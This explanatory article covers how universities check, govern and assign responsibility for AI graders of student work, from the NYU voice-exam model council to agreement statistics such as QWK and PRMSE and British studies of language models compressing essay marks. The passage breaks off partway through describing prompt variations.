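# How universities govern AI graders: checking agreement with human markers, settling disputed marks and deciding who has the final say

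## What is an AI grader, and where does it enter a university's marking process?

An AI grader is a computer system that proposes or assigns marks for student work. Most AI graders now in use are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a script (one student's essay, exam paper or answer) with written instructions and often a rubric, the list of criteria for awarding marks. It returns a mark, usually with comments. Traditionally, markers such as lecturers, tutors and teaching assistants have read and marked each script themselves. A university that brings in an AI grader must therefore check how closely the grader's marks agree with those of human markers. People who study AI marking sometimes call this agreement "alignment", a word with a broader meaning elsewhere in AI. The university must also decide what happens when the marks differ, and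 who is responsible for the mark on the student's record.

### An oral exam at New York University

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe a final exam they ran at New York University's Stern School of Business for 36 undergraduates in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students on their AI product management course had been handing in good written projects, but in class many could not explain a single decision in their own work. So a voice program questioned each student aloud, and a "council" of three language models (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5) marked the transcript.

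Each model first marked the transcript alone, scoring five criteria from 0 to 4 for a total out of 20 and giving quotations as evidence. Each model then received the other two models' marks and reasons, under neutral labels, and revised its own marks. Finally Claude, in a separate role as "chair", combined everything into one mark and a feedback report. Using the models for the whole autumn group cost $10.30, plus a $99 monthly voice subscription. Ipeirotis and Rizakos put the cost of two human examiners at about $750.

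In autumn, Gemini's first-round marks averaged 16.3 and Claude's 13.0, a gap of about a sixth of the scale. With only one model, a student's result would have depended heavily on the choice of supplier. After the second round, the three models gave identical marks on 74% of the individual criteria, up from 29%. The models may have reasoned better, or they may have been pulled towards numbers they had already seen, an effect called anchoring. Ipeirotis and Rizakos lean towards better reasoning because the models cited the transcript for their changes, though they cannot rule out anchoring. The citations are fairly weak evidence, since a language model can produce a justification for almost any mark.

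Models that agree with each other may not agree with human markers. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn exams, and the instructor's marks came closest to those of Gemini, the most generous of the three models. When shown the quotations behind the lower marks, the instructor conceded most of them. The comparison was informal, and the instructor made allowances for topics the course had taught badly. Dropping Gemini would have raised agreement among the models on the autumn totals from 0.83 to 0.97, on a statistic where 1 is perfect, but would also have removed the model closest to the instructor's first marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they have shown only consistency among models, and that establishing correctness still requires experts to re-mark exams without seeing the AI marks.

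Ipeirotis told the student newspaper WSN (2026) that the AI marks were "more consistent" than his own. Only two students asked for a re-mark, and neither gained a point. The system has since become *Viva*, an NYU Stern service that is also open to instructors elsewhere. More than 1,000 students have used it. It now proposes each mark and, by default, holds it until the instructor releases it.

### Kinds of AI grader

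Machines marked essays long before chatbots existed. Williamson compares the main kinds of marking system in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England. The systems differ in whether an expert can explain a mark, whether the same script always gets the same mark, and who controls the material used to develop the system.

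| Kind of AI grader | Can an expert explain how it reached a mark? | Same script, same mark? | Who controls the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine built on chosen text features | Yes | Yes | Its builders |
| Neural network trained from scratch on marked scripts | No | Yes | Its builders |
| Language model fine-tuned on marked scripts | No | Not necessarily | Its builders, for the marked scripts only |
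| Prompted language model | No | Not necessarily | The model's developer |

In a feature-based engine, designers pick measurable properties of a text, such as the complexity of its vocabulary, and fit a formula that predicts human marks from them. Engines for marking essays are well established in the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, and in TOEFL, a test of English. Designers can see everything that goes into the formula, so they have to decide whether to include properties such as essay length, which may bring the engine's marks closer to human marks even though no rubric rewards length as such.

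A neural network trained on marked scripts finds its own patterns in them, without a list of features to look for, and many of those patterns mean nothing to a human reader. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing language model using marked scripts. Both kinds of system can pick up the markers' prejudices along with their standards.

A prompted language model, the kind used in the NYU council, has not been trained on marked scripts for the task, so human judgement guides its marking only through the rubric and the instructions. It therefore avoids the biases of a particular set of markers, but it may have others from the text it was trained on, which the university cannot inspect. It is practical because it needs no stock of marked answers. Williamson observes that setters of school examinations rarely reuse questions, so such a stock seldom exists. Much university coursework has the same problem.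 Williamson also reports, from research published in 2024 and 2025, that systems built for one question still tend to mark essays more accurately than general-purpose ones.

The model can also change. Ipeirotis and Rizakos moved to a newer version of Gemini between their two groups of students, and Gemini's first-round lead over Claude fell from 3.25 points to 1.97. The students and the exam had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the new version.

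### From marker to board of examiners

The University of Westminster's *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026) sets out one British university's procedure in detail. An essay might count for half of a final-year module, or course unit, with 240 students.

The module leader allocates the essay to a marker. The marker compares it with the criteria and uses academic judgement to award a mark. One marker is usually enough. Westminster uses double marking, in which a second person marks the work afresh, only for dissertations, other work with a large effect on the degree, and cases where a professional body requires it.

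The next step is moderation, which checks the marking as a whole. A colleague, the internal moderator, reviews a sample of the essays with their marks and feedback. For a module of this size, the sample must contain at least 15% of the essays, or 36, including every essay up to two marks below the pass mark. The moderator can confirm the marking or decline to confirm it, but cannot change any marks. If the moderator declines, another marker reviews the same sample. If that marker cannot confirm the marking either, the university must re-mark every essay the original marker marked. The module leader also checks all the marks for unexplained outliers.

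The external examiner, normally an academic from another university, comes next. At Westminster, the examiner usually sees 10% to 25% of the work, here 24 to 60 essays, and can recommend raising or lowering every mark by the same amount or re-marking the whole group. Westminster does not let external examiners serve as extra markers or settle differences between markers. UKSCQA's *External Examining Principles*, a statement from the UK's standing committee on quality in higher education, likewise describes their role as advising the university and, where necessary, challenging it.

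The marks finally go to a board of examiners, the committee that confirms marks and awards. Some universities divide this work, as in Canterbury Christ Church University's *External Examiner Procedure*, which has one stage for ratifying module marks and another for deciding progression and awards. A student who still objects can appeal, but usually only about how the university arrived at the mark, because universities generally refuse to reopen academic judgement.

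Most of the 240 essays, then, have had only one reader when they reach the board. If an AI grader replaces that person and nothing else in the procedure changes, most will reach the board without any human having read them. The re-marking rule would also apply to more essays if the AI grader marked the whole module and proved unreliable. All 240 would have to be marked again, compared with 60 when one of four human markers with equal shares is unreliable.

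American universities mostly don't use external examiners or boards of this kind. Responsibility for grades rests with the instructor of record, the person formally in charge of a course. At the University of Minnesota that instructor is "accountable for all grades given to students", even when teaching assistants do the marking. Minnesota also requires everyone who marks to be formally affiliated with the course. This rule was plainly written for people, and it gives an AI grader no formal status of its own.

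### Five ways to combine machine and human marking

The International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) published the *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* in 2022. The guidelines list five arrangements, which differ in where the machine's mark enters the marking process. The updated edition, which ATP announced in July 2025, lists the same five.

1. Fully automated marking with no human review. The machine's mark is the final mark.
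2. Fully automated marking with some human review. The machine marks every script and people check some of them. Williamson points to an awkward consequence: if a checker finds a bad mark that nobody can explain, the university may have to re-mark everything.
3. Partly automated marking. The machine's mark stands for most scripts, and the rest go to human markers. Texas does this in its school tests: in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, answers that the engine marked with low confidence went to people. The cost is that different students have their work judged in different ways.
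4. Combined marking. Every script gets a human mark and a machine mark. The machine's mark may serve only as a check, with a large gap sending the script to a second person, or it may count towards the final mark through an average or a weighted formula. If the two marks are produced separately, the human marker is safe from anchoring.
5. Fully human marking. No machine mark enters at all.

A university can choose a different arrangement for each question in an exam. The ITC and ATP allow for this because a system may mark some questions well and others badly. They also recommend some human marking alongside any automated marking, as quality control.

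The audit rule that Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe comes closest to the second arrangement. A person reviews an exam when the models still disagree by more than a set amount, which in spring 2026 meant one student in 37. The current version of Viva is harder to classify because instructors can use the same software and settings in different ways. Some may read every transcript before releasing the marks, an option that Williamson adds to the list, though he notes that it saves no effort and invites uncritical approval. If they read only a few transcripts and release the remaining marks unchecked, they are using the second arrangement.

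### AI-assisted and AI-generated marking

University policies tend to use a simpler division. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025), written for the London School of Economics (LSE), distinguishes AI-assisted marking, in which educators use AI tools but keep oversight and the final decision at every stage, from AI-generated marking, in which a system produces marks or feedback "with minimal or no human involvement". LSE permits the first and forbids the second, under a pilot for 2025/26 that excludes dissertations on taught programmes. AI also may not replace a second marker or a moderator.

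Their examples permit only narrow uses of AI, and the tool never proposes a mark in any of them. In one, a lecturer with more than 100 essays reads each one and notes which criteria it met and roughly how well. The lecturer gives these anonymous notes, but not the essay, to Microsoft's Copilot, then edits the feedback it drafts. In another, a teaching assistant uses AI to check whether the praise in the comments fits the grade.

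A system like Viva falls between the two. The instructor decides the final mark, which sounds like assistance, but the models do the first reading, and LSE expects educators to do that themselves "except in specific circumstances". Many AI graders propose a mark that a lecturer then confirms, so a university that borrows LSE's terms should state whether this counts as assisted marking.

LSE exempts multiple-choice tests and online quizzes because automated marking of them was established practice before generative AI. A better reason is that the author of a multiple-choice question decides which option is right before the exam, and the machine only matches answers to a key, as mechanical scanners did in the 1930s. The ITC and ATP therefore ask for 100% agreement with an independent human marker on such questions wherever possible. For open answers, they give 70% exact agreement as an example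 minimum.

Marking even a one-word answer takes some judgement. Williamson points out that when the answer is "oxygen", an examiner has to decide which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol. But the examiner can write those decisions down in advance and apply them to everyone, which is rarely possible with an essay.

### What a university has to decide

A university first decides who may approve an AI grader, for what kind of work and on what evidence. The NYU exam went ahead without any blind re-marking by experts, which a university might accept for a practice quiz but not for a final exam. Someone then has to monitor the system once it is running. The ITC and ATP recommend repeating the original checks after any software update.

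The university also needs a rule for discrepancies between models, and its exact wording can determine whether a person reviews an exam. Suppose Claude gives an exam 12 out of 20 while GPT-5 and Gemini give it 14. Under the rule in Ipeirotis and Rizakos's paper, a person must review it because Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point. NYU Stern now flags an exam only when the models differ by more than three points on the total or more than two on a single criterion, so this one might not be flagged.

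Students need a written procedure for disputes, including whether a person will read the script again. Williamson considers it essential to state, wherever a machine produces marks, who is accountable for the final mark, and whether the human or the machine decides it or only checks it.

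## How is agreement between an AI grader and human markers measured?

Rules for flagging large gaps between marks apply to one script at a time. To judge an AI grader as a whole, a university has to compare the grader's marks with human marks on many scripts and summarise the differences. Several statistics can be used for this, and one can suggest good agreement where another suggests poor agreement for the same set of marks.

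The ten invented essays below serve as an example throughout. Marks are out of 100, and the classes are those of British degrees: a First is 70 or above, an upper second 60 to 69, a lower second 50 to 59 and a Third 40 to 49.

| Essay | Human mark | AI mark | AI minus human | Human class | AI class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 54 | +12 | Third | Lower second |
| 2 | 48 | 56 | +8 | Third | Lower second |
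| 3 | 55 | 58 | +3 | Lower second | Lower second |
| 4 | 58 | 60 | +2 | Lower second | Upper second |
| 5 | 62 | 62 | 0 | Upper second | Upper second |
| 6 | 64 | 62 | −2 | Upper second | Upper second |
| 7 | 66 | 63 | −3 | Upper second | Upper second |
| 8 | 68 | 64 | −4 | Upper second | Upper second |
| 9 | 72 | 65 | −7 | First | Upper second |
| 10 | 78 | 67 | −11 | First | Upper second |

The AI grader marks weak essays too high and strong ones too low, a pattern known as compression. The human markers gave two Firsts and two Thirds, but the AI grader gave none of either.

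### Exact and adjacent agreement

The simplest statistic is the share of scripts that get the same mark from both sides:

exact agreement = scripts with identical marks ÷ all scripts

Only essay 5 qualifies, so exact agreement on marks is 10%. On degree classes it is 50%.

Adjacent agreement also includes near misses, so it depends on what counts as near. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), a study of 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, counts marks within three of each other. That gives 50% here. If a neighbouring class counts as near, adjacent agreement is 100%, even though no student gets a First.

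These percentages are hard to compare between universities because two markers match more often when they have fewer marks to choose from, and British universities often allow only certain marks. Corsi and colleagues found 17 permitted marks at Cambridge and Nottingham and 32 at Manchester Metropolitan. Some matches also happen by chance. A program that gave every essay an upper second would get four of the ten classes right, only one fewer than the AI grader.

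### Kappa and quadratic weighted kappa

Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of matches when each of the ten human classes is paired with each of the ten AI classes. Of these 100 pairs, 34 match, so chance agreement is 0.34. Kappa is therefore (0.50 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The program that gives everyone an upper second has a kappa of exactly 0. But kappa gives every mismatch the same weight, whether the AI turns a First into a Third or into an upper second.

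Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares each gap, so a gap of two classes counts four times as much as a gap of one:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap in the actual pairs ÷ average squared gap in all possible pairs)

Five of the ten essays are one class out, so the average squared gap is 0.5. Across all 100 possible pairs of an AI mark and a human mark, the average is 1.26. QWK is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.26, or 0.60.

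QWK depends on the scale used, and is 0.66 when calculated from the marks, compared with 0.60 from the classes. QWK tends to be lower on short scales, while exact agreement tends to be higher, according to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE. QWK also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the human and AI columns were swapped, so that the AI grader exaggerated differences between essays, QWK would still be 0.60.

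Corsi and colleagues also report a normalised QWK, which divides QWK by the highest value possible given how often the AI and the human markers each awarded each mark. This measures only how well they agree on the order of the scripts. In the example it is 1.00, because rearranging the AI marks could not bring them any closer to the human marks, so it does not reflect the compression at all.

Kappa also depends on which scripts are chosen. Without the two weakest and two strongest essays, kappa on the classes rises from 0.24 to 0.57, though the AI grader has not changed. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) also warn that when people re-mark old scripts, kappa can be biased if the scripts were chosen by their original marks and the analysis ignores this. A university may have good reason to include extra Firsts and Thirds in a test, but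 the resulting kappa will not describe an ordinary module.

### Rank correlation, average error and bias

Rank correlation measures whether the two sides put the scripts in the same order. Spearman's version is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of scripts. In the example, the ranks differ only for essays 5 and 6, which tie at 62 in the AI marks and so share the rank 5.5. The squared differences add up to 0.5, and the rank correlation is 0.997. The correlation would be the same if the AI grader gave every essay 20 fewer marks.

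The Pearson correlation, which uses the marks themselves, is also very high, at 0.996. This means the AI marks rise almost in a straight line with the human marks, but the correlation doesn't measure how steeply. Two essays that are 10 marks apart in the human marks are about 3.7 marks apart in the AI marks. Corsi and colleagues found even flatter slopes for three current language models.

Mean absolute error gives the typical size of the gap in marks:

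mean absolute error = sum of the gaps, ignoring plus and minus signs ÷ number of scripts

In the example, the mean absolute error is 52 ÷ 10, or 5.2 marks. This is probably the easiest figure to explain to a lecturer or a student, but it doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall. The six middle essays are out by 2.3 marks on average and the other four by 9.5. Squaring the gaps before averaging them gives more weight to the large ones. The mean squared error is 42, and its square root is 6.5 marks.

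Bias keeps the signs:

bias = average AI mark − average human mark

The averages are 61.1 and 61.3, so bias is −0.2. The generous marks for weak essays almost exactly cancel the harsh marks for strong ones. Dividing bias by the standard deviation of the human marks, which measures their spread and is 10.3 here, gives the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = bias ÷ standard deviation of human marks

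The result is −0.02. Standardising lets analysts compare assessments with different scales, but errors in opposite directions still cancel out. Some analysts divide by a pooled standard deviation from both sets of marks, which makes no practical difference here.

### Proportional reduction in mean squared error

All the statistics so far compare the AI mark with whatever mark the script happened to get from a human. Another marker might have given a different one. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) instead compares the AI mark with the script's "true score", the average mark it would get from a very large pool of trained markers:

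PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 1 means the AI grader predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every script the average mark.

Suppose the ten human marks are averages from such a pool. Their variance is 106.8, so PRMSE is 1 − 42 ÷ 106.8, or 0.61. An equivalent formula, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) set out in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, splits the result into parts:

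PRMSE = r² − (bias ÷ SD of true scores)² − (r − SD of AI marks ÷ SD of true scores)²

SD stands for standard deviation, and r is the correlation between AI marks and true scores. The first term is 0.991. Bias subtracts only 0.0004 from it, while the narrow spread of the AI marks subtracts 0.384 and so accounts for almost all of the shortfall.

Nobody knows the true scores in practice, but an analyst can estimate how much of the variation in marks is marking error if some scripts have two independent human marks. Suppose the human marks in a large module have a variance of 100, and two markers' marks correlate at 0.70. The estimated variance of the true scores is then 70, and the other 30 is marking error. If the mean squared error between the AI marks and single human marks is 51, about 30 of that comes from the human markers, leaving 21 as the AI's error against the true scores. PRMSE is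 1 − 21 ÷ 70, or 0.70. Treating the single human marks as the true scores would have given 1 − 51 ÷ 100, or 0.49.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE alongside QWK for this reason, and notes that PRMSE needs more than one human mark per script. Having second human marks for only a subset of scripts can be enough. Casabianca and colleagues had them for 568 of their 11,532 test takers.

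Moderate bias barely lowers PRMSE. In the example, taking 2.6 marks off every student, a quarter of the standard deviation, would reduce it by only about 0.06. The term "true score" is also misleading, because it means the markers' consensus, including any mistake they all make.

### How far do human markers agree?

Human markers disagree with one another, sometimes widely. Corsi and colleagues collected the published figures for British degree marking. In psychology, Dracup (1997) found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units, and lower ones on optional units. Laming (1990) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of markers who marked university exam answers blind. Reviews of research on marking in higher education report almost every level of agreement from none to perfect, depending on the task, the subject and the number of students.

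This disagreement limits how closely even a perfect AI grader could match a human marker. If it gave every script its true score, its marks would still differ from any one marker's, because markers make errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses this reasoning to calculate the highest QWK an ideal system could reach. In the simplest case, with unrounded marks and equally reliable markers, the limits depend only on r, the correlation between two human markers. The highest correlation between the AI grader and one marker is the square root of r, and the highest QWK is 2r ÷ (1 + r).

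| Correlation between two markers | Highest correlation for a perfect AI grader | Highest QWK for a perfect AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

So at the bottom of the published range, even a perfect AI grader would look mediocre. The 0.996 correlation in the ten-essay example would be practically impossible to get against single human marks in a real module of any size.

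One way to allow for this is to measure "degradation", the drop in agreement when a machine replaces one of two human markers:

degradation = QWK between two human markers − QWK between AI grader and human marker

McCaffrey and colleagues give made-up figures for a social studies test. On one question, QWK is 0.85 between two human markers and 0.50 between a human marker and the machine, a degradation of 0.35. On another, the figures are 0.55 and 0.60, so degradation is negative (−0.05). This can happen because a comparison between two human markers includes both markers' errors, while a comparison with the machine includes one marker's errors and the machine's.

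Low degradation is reassuring only if the human markers agree reasonably well with each other. If their QWK is 0.47 and the AI grader's QWK with them is 0.38, the degradation is only 0.09. McCaffrey and colleagues say that human reliability of around 0.30 or less suggests markers may not be using the rubric properly. They also report that when human markers' QWK was below 0.60, the systems ETS trained on their marks were nearly always too inaccurate to use.

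Many universities have no baseline because most essays get only one mark, as at Westminster. Corsi and colleagues had only single moderated marks from their three universities, so they used studies from the 1990s. A university that wants its own baseline has to pay people to mark some scripts again without seeing the first mark. If the second markers can see it, anchoring may make agreement look better than it is.

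### Published thresholds

The best-known thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. (This is David Williamson of ETS. Joanna Williamson wrote the Ofqual paper.) As Casabianca and colleagues report them, they are:

- a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human marks
- degradation of less than 0.10
- a standardised mean difference of less than 0.15

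The threshold is 0.70 because its square is about 0.5, which means the machine's marks account for roughly half the variation in the human marks. That is not a demanding standard, and the original guidelines were for machines that complement human marking in high-stakes tests. Joanna Williamson points out that the 2012 paper suggests stricter criteria may be advisable when the machine is the only marker.

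The word "or" also matters, because an AI grader can pass on correlation and fail on QWK. The grader in the ten-essay example easily passes on correlation (0.996) and standardised mean difference (−0.02), but fails on QWK, which is 0.60 for classes and 0.66 for marks. A university that relied on correlation could therefore approve a system that never awards a First.

QWK can also mislead, particularly if someone adjusts the marks to improve it. In the example, stretching the AI marks until they have the same average and spread as the human marks puts all ten essays in the right class, but only because the AI grader had the order almost perfectly right. Corsi and colleagues tried both adjustments, correcting the average and stretching the spread, on real assignments marked by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a fixed number of marks to correct the bias raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut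 the mean absolute error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching the marks as well raised QWK to 0.49, but the mean absolute error rose to 7.6, worse than before any correction. Stretching restores the spread of the marks but also enlarges the individual errors, and a university would need to see both statistics to notice this.

ETS has since moved away from fixed cut-offs. McCaffrey and colleagues say there is generally "no single acceptable threshold" and that thresholds should be checkpoints within a wider judgement. They prefer PRMSE to QWK when human markers are unreliable. As a rough guide, they suggest that a value above 0.95 means AI marks are interchangeable with human marks for most purposes, while a value below 0.70 means there is very little evidence that the marks measure what the rubric intends.

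Between those values, they ask how much the case for the AI grader rests on its agreement with human markers, whether its marks will directly replace human marks, and how much harm wrong marks could do. They also advise everyone with an interest in the decision to agree on the threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody chooses a figure the system has already passed.

An experiment by Casabianca and colleagues helps explain why the answer depends on how the marks are used. They took one question from an English test for school students, on which the machine's PRMSE was 0.986, added random noise to the machine's marks, and recalculated each student's final result. In a shortened version of the test, the question carried 8.7% of the available points. With the original machine marks, 98.8% of students were placed at the same one of four performance levels as with human marks. That fell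 to 90.0% when noise had lowered PRMSE to 0.46.

The study used a single question, so its exact figures may not apply to other tests. But the effect grew with the question's share of the total, and a university essay can easily count for half a module. This is a reason to set the threshold well above 0.70 if an AI grader's mark will stand without a human one. Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question with a QWK of 0.86, a standardised mean difference of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25, so a good result on one statistic can't substitute for another.

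### Testing for unequal treatment of student groups

An AI grader can agree well with markers overall and still put one group of students at a disadvantage. The usual check compares AI and human marks within each group:

group difference = (group's average AI mark − group's average human mark) ÷ standard deviation of all human marks

McCaffrey and colleagues say common limits are 0.10 or 0.15 in either direction. They also recommend calculating confidence intervals because many groups are small.

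Suppose part-time students wrote essays 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 in the example and full-time students wrote the rest. On average, the AI grader gives the part-time students 3.8 marks more than the human markers do, and the full-time students 4.2 marks fewer. The standardised differences for the two groups are 0.37 and −0.41, both far outside the limits, although the difference for all ten essays is −0.02.

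Compression explains nearly all of this apparent favouritism. The part-time students wrote weaker essays on average, and the AI grader marks weak essays generously whoever writes them. To separate the two effects, an analyst can fit a straight line that predicts the AI mark from the human mark, then check whether either group tends to lie above or below it. Measured this way, the gap between the groups shrinks from 8.0 marks to about 0.4. ETS also uses a simpler adjustment, which rescales both sets of marks to the same average and spread before comparing them. This reduces the differences to 0.05 in each direction.

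The full-time students have still lost marks. The unadjusted difference measures what happens to each group, and the adjusted difference helps explain why. If compression is the cause, the university needs to deal with marks at the top and bottom of the range. If a gap remains between essays of equal quality, the AI grader may be reacting to something in the students' writing that should not count.

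Comparing students with the same human mark has a flaw, however, because human marks contain errors. Imagine two groups with average marks of 55 and 67, in a module where two markers' marks correlate at 0.70 within each group. A student in each group gets 65. In the weaker group, a 65 is more likely to be the result of generous marking; in the stronger group, it is more likely to be the result of harsh marking. The best estimate of each student's true score is:

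estimated true score = group average + 0.70 × (mark − group average)

This gives 62.0 for the first student and 65.6 for the second. An AI grader that always gave the true score would therefore tend to give the second student 3.6 marks more, and the comparison would wrongly make the grader look unfair.

For this reason McCaffrey and colleagues suggest treating scripts as equivalent when their true scores are equal, following a method that Johnson and McCaffrey proposed in 2021. A simple version of the correction is:

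adjusted difference = difference in average AI marks − slope × difference in average human marks

The slope is how many marks the AI mark rises for each extra human mark within a group, divided by the correlation between two markers. For the perfect AI grader, the uncorrected slope is 0.70, and dividing it by the correlation, also 0.70, makes it 1. The adjusted difference is then 12 − 1 × 12, or zero. Without that division, the formula would give 12 − 0.70 × 12, the same false gap of 3.6 marks. Joanna Williamson describes work by Johnson and Zhang (2024) that calculates the difference both with and without adjusting for true score.

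All these tests measure fairness against human marks. If markers generally undervalue essays in a particular dialect, the true scores will include that prejudice, and an AI grader that reproduces it will pass them.

### Why agreement does not show validity

An assessment is valid to the extent that its marks reflect what it is supposed to measure. Agreement with human markers is evidence of validity, but it doesn't show how the AI grader arrived at its marks. Suppose the human markers in the example rewarded the quality of the argument and the AI grader rewarded length. If the students with better arguments also wrote more, every statistic above would be the same as if the AI grader had rewarded argument too, but it would give a poor mark to a short, brilliant essay.

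McCaffrey and colleagues illustrate this with school tests, where reading and mathematics scores often correlate strongly, yet nobody would use one test in place of the other. They also explain why a gap between an AI grader and a marker can be more serious than an equal gap between two markers. Markers have individual quirks, but if the university allocates scripts at random, chance determines which students are affected. An AI grader can make the same kind of error on every script with a certain feature, repeatedly penalising the same kind of student.

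There is some evidence that AI graders and human markers rely on different things. Barkaoui and Woodworth note that automated essay scoring systems may use different criteria from human raters, or weight the same criteria differently. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. Human marks were reliably associated with five of these features, and the average marks of three language models with 20. Part of this difference is probably statistical, because averaging three models reduces random variation and makes any association easier to detect. The difference is still a reason to examine what an AI grader rewards as well as how often it agrees with human markers.

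Joanna Williamson points out that if agreement is the only evidence a university has, it can claim only that the AI grader predicts the marks people would have given, not that it assesses the work in the same way or better. Those stronger claims need other evidence, such as whether the marks relate sensibly to the same students' results elsewhere, and whether nonsense written in fluent academic prose gets a low mark.

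The prediction may also stop working once students know about the AI grader. Most tests of agreement use old scripts, which students wrote for a human reader. The 2012 framework says students are very likely to change how they write if they know a machine will be marking. If length earns marks, students will write longer essays, and length will no longer be a sign of a good argument.

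## How closely do current AI graders agree with university markers?

Recent AI graders often come within a point of a teaching assistant's mark on short calculus answers. They agree less closely with human markers on essays. They usually give average essays a sensible mark, but most of them mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Agreement also varies so much between universities that the same model can look promising at one and poor at another.

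### A test at three British universities

Corsi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on essays. They used 761 psychology assignments that staff had already marked for students' degrees at the University of Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan University (456) and the University of Nottingham (172). In March 2026, three language models each marked all 761: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model, because Google limited how quickly they could use its larger ones.

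Each model received one script at a time, with instructions but no marked examples, much as it would if a lecturer were marking with a chatbot. Corsi and colleagues used 153 scripts to choose the best prompt for each model. The results below come from the other 608.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Best QWK, any model or combination | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
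| Rank correlation, single models | 0.58 to 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Mean absolute error in marks, single models | 5.0 to 6.3 | 5.1 to 5.9 | 8.3 to 8.6 |
| Same degree class as the human mark, single models | 55% to 62% | 48% to 57% | 34% to 37% |
| Human marks in the upper second class | 53% | about 50% | 36% |

Every QWK is below the common threshold of 0.70. The correlations at Cambridge fall within the published range for pairs of human markers in psychology (0.47 to 0.93), but those at the other two universities fall below it.

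The last two rows of the table are the most discouraging, because a program that gave every script an upper second would have matched the human class on 36% of the Manchester Metropolitan scripts, about as often as the models did. The models' marks still contained some information, since better scripts tended to get higher marks.

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at the other two universities, where Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest.

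It is unclear why the universities differ so much. When the three models' marks were averaged, the mean absolute error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Cambridge had more marks in the 60s, where the models make their smallest errors, but Corsi and colleagues attribute only 0.4 marks of the gap to the mix of degree classes. Even among scripts with human marks in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

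The type of work may have contributed. All the Cambridge scripts were exam essays, while Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework and included research reports. The models undermarked those reports by 6.0 marks on average, compared with 1.4 for the university's coursework essays. Human marking may also have been less consistent at one university than another, but nobody can check this because each script had only one human mark. The 761 scripts came from only 125 students, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns*. That is about six scripts per student, so the study is a smaller sample of students' writing than the number of scripts suggests.

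### Errors on the weakest and strongest work

The models' errors depended heavily on the human mark:

| Human mark | Average error of the AI marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above | −11.9 |

An AI grader would typically give about 63 to a script that a human marker gave 75, making it an upper second instead of a First. When human markers placed two scripts 10 marks apart, the AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. Every model compressed the marks in this way at every university.

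Firsts would lose some marks even with a perfect AI grader, because very high human marks often include some luck. In a group averaging 63, the best estimate of the true score for a script marked 75 is 71.4 if two markers' marks correlate at 0.70, and 68.6 if they correlate at 0.47. Unreliable human marks could explain roughly 4 to 6 of the 12 marks that the average First lost, but probably not the rest.

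Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found even stronger compression with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. They chose 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university to cover a wide range of marks. The models marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined those marks using the module's weights. On average, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67.

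The average marks showed almost none of this. Depending on the model and prompt, the AI's average overall mark ranged from 3.6 marks below the human average to 7.3 above it, but its marks for individual essays were up to 24 below the human mark or 21 above it. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark per essay, and they used it to select extreme cases. This exaggerates compression, but hardly enough for essays marked 50 and 80 to get similar AI marks.

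### Changing the prompt

Corsi and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help. They varied three parts of the prompt, with three versions of each, which makes 27 combinations:

- the rubric: none, a short description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric
- guidance on the spread of marks: none, the percentage of earlier scripts in each class, or those percentages with a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle
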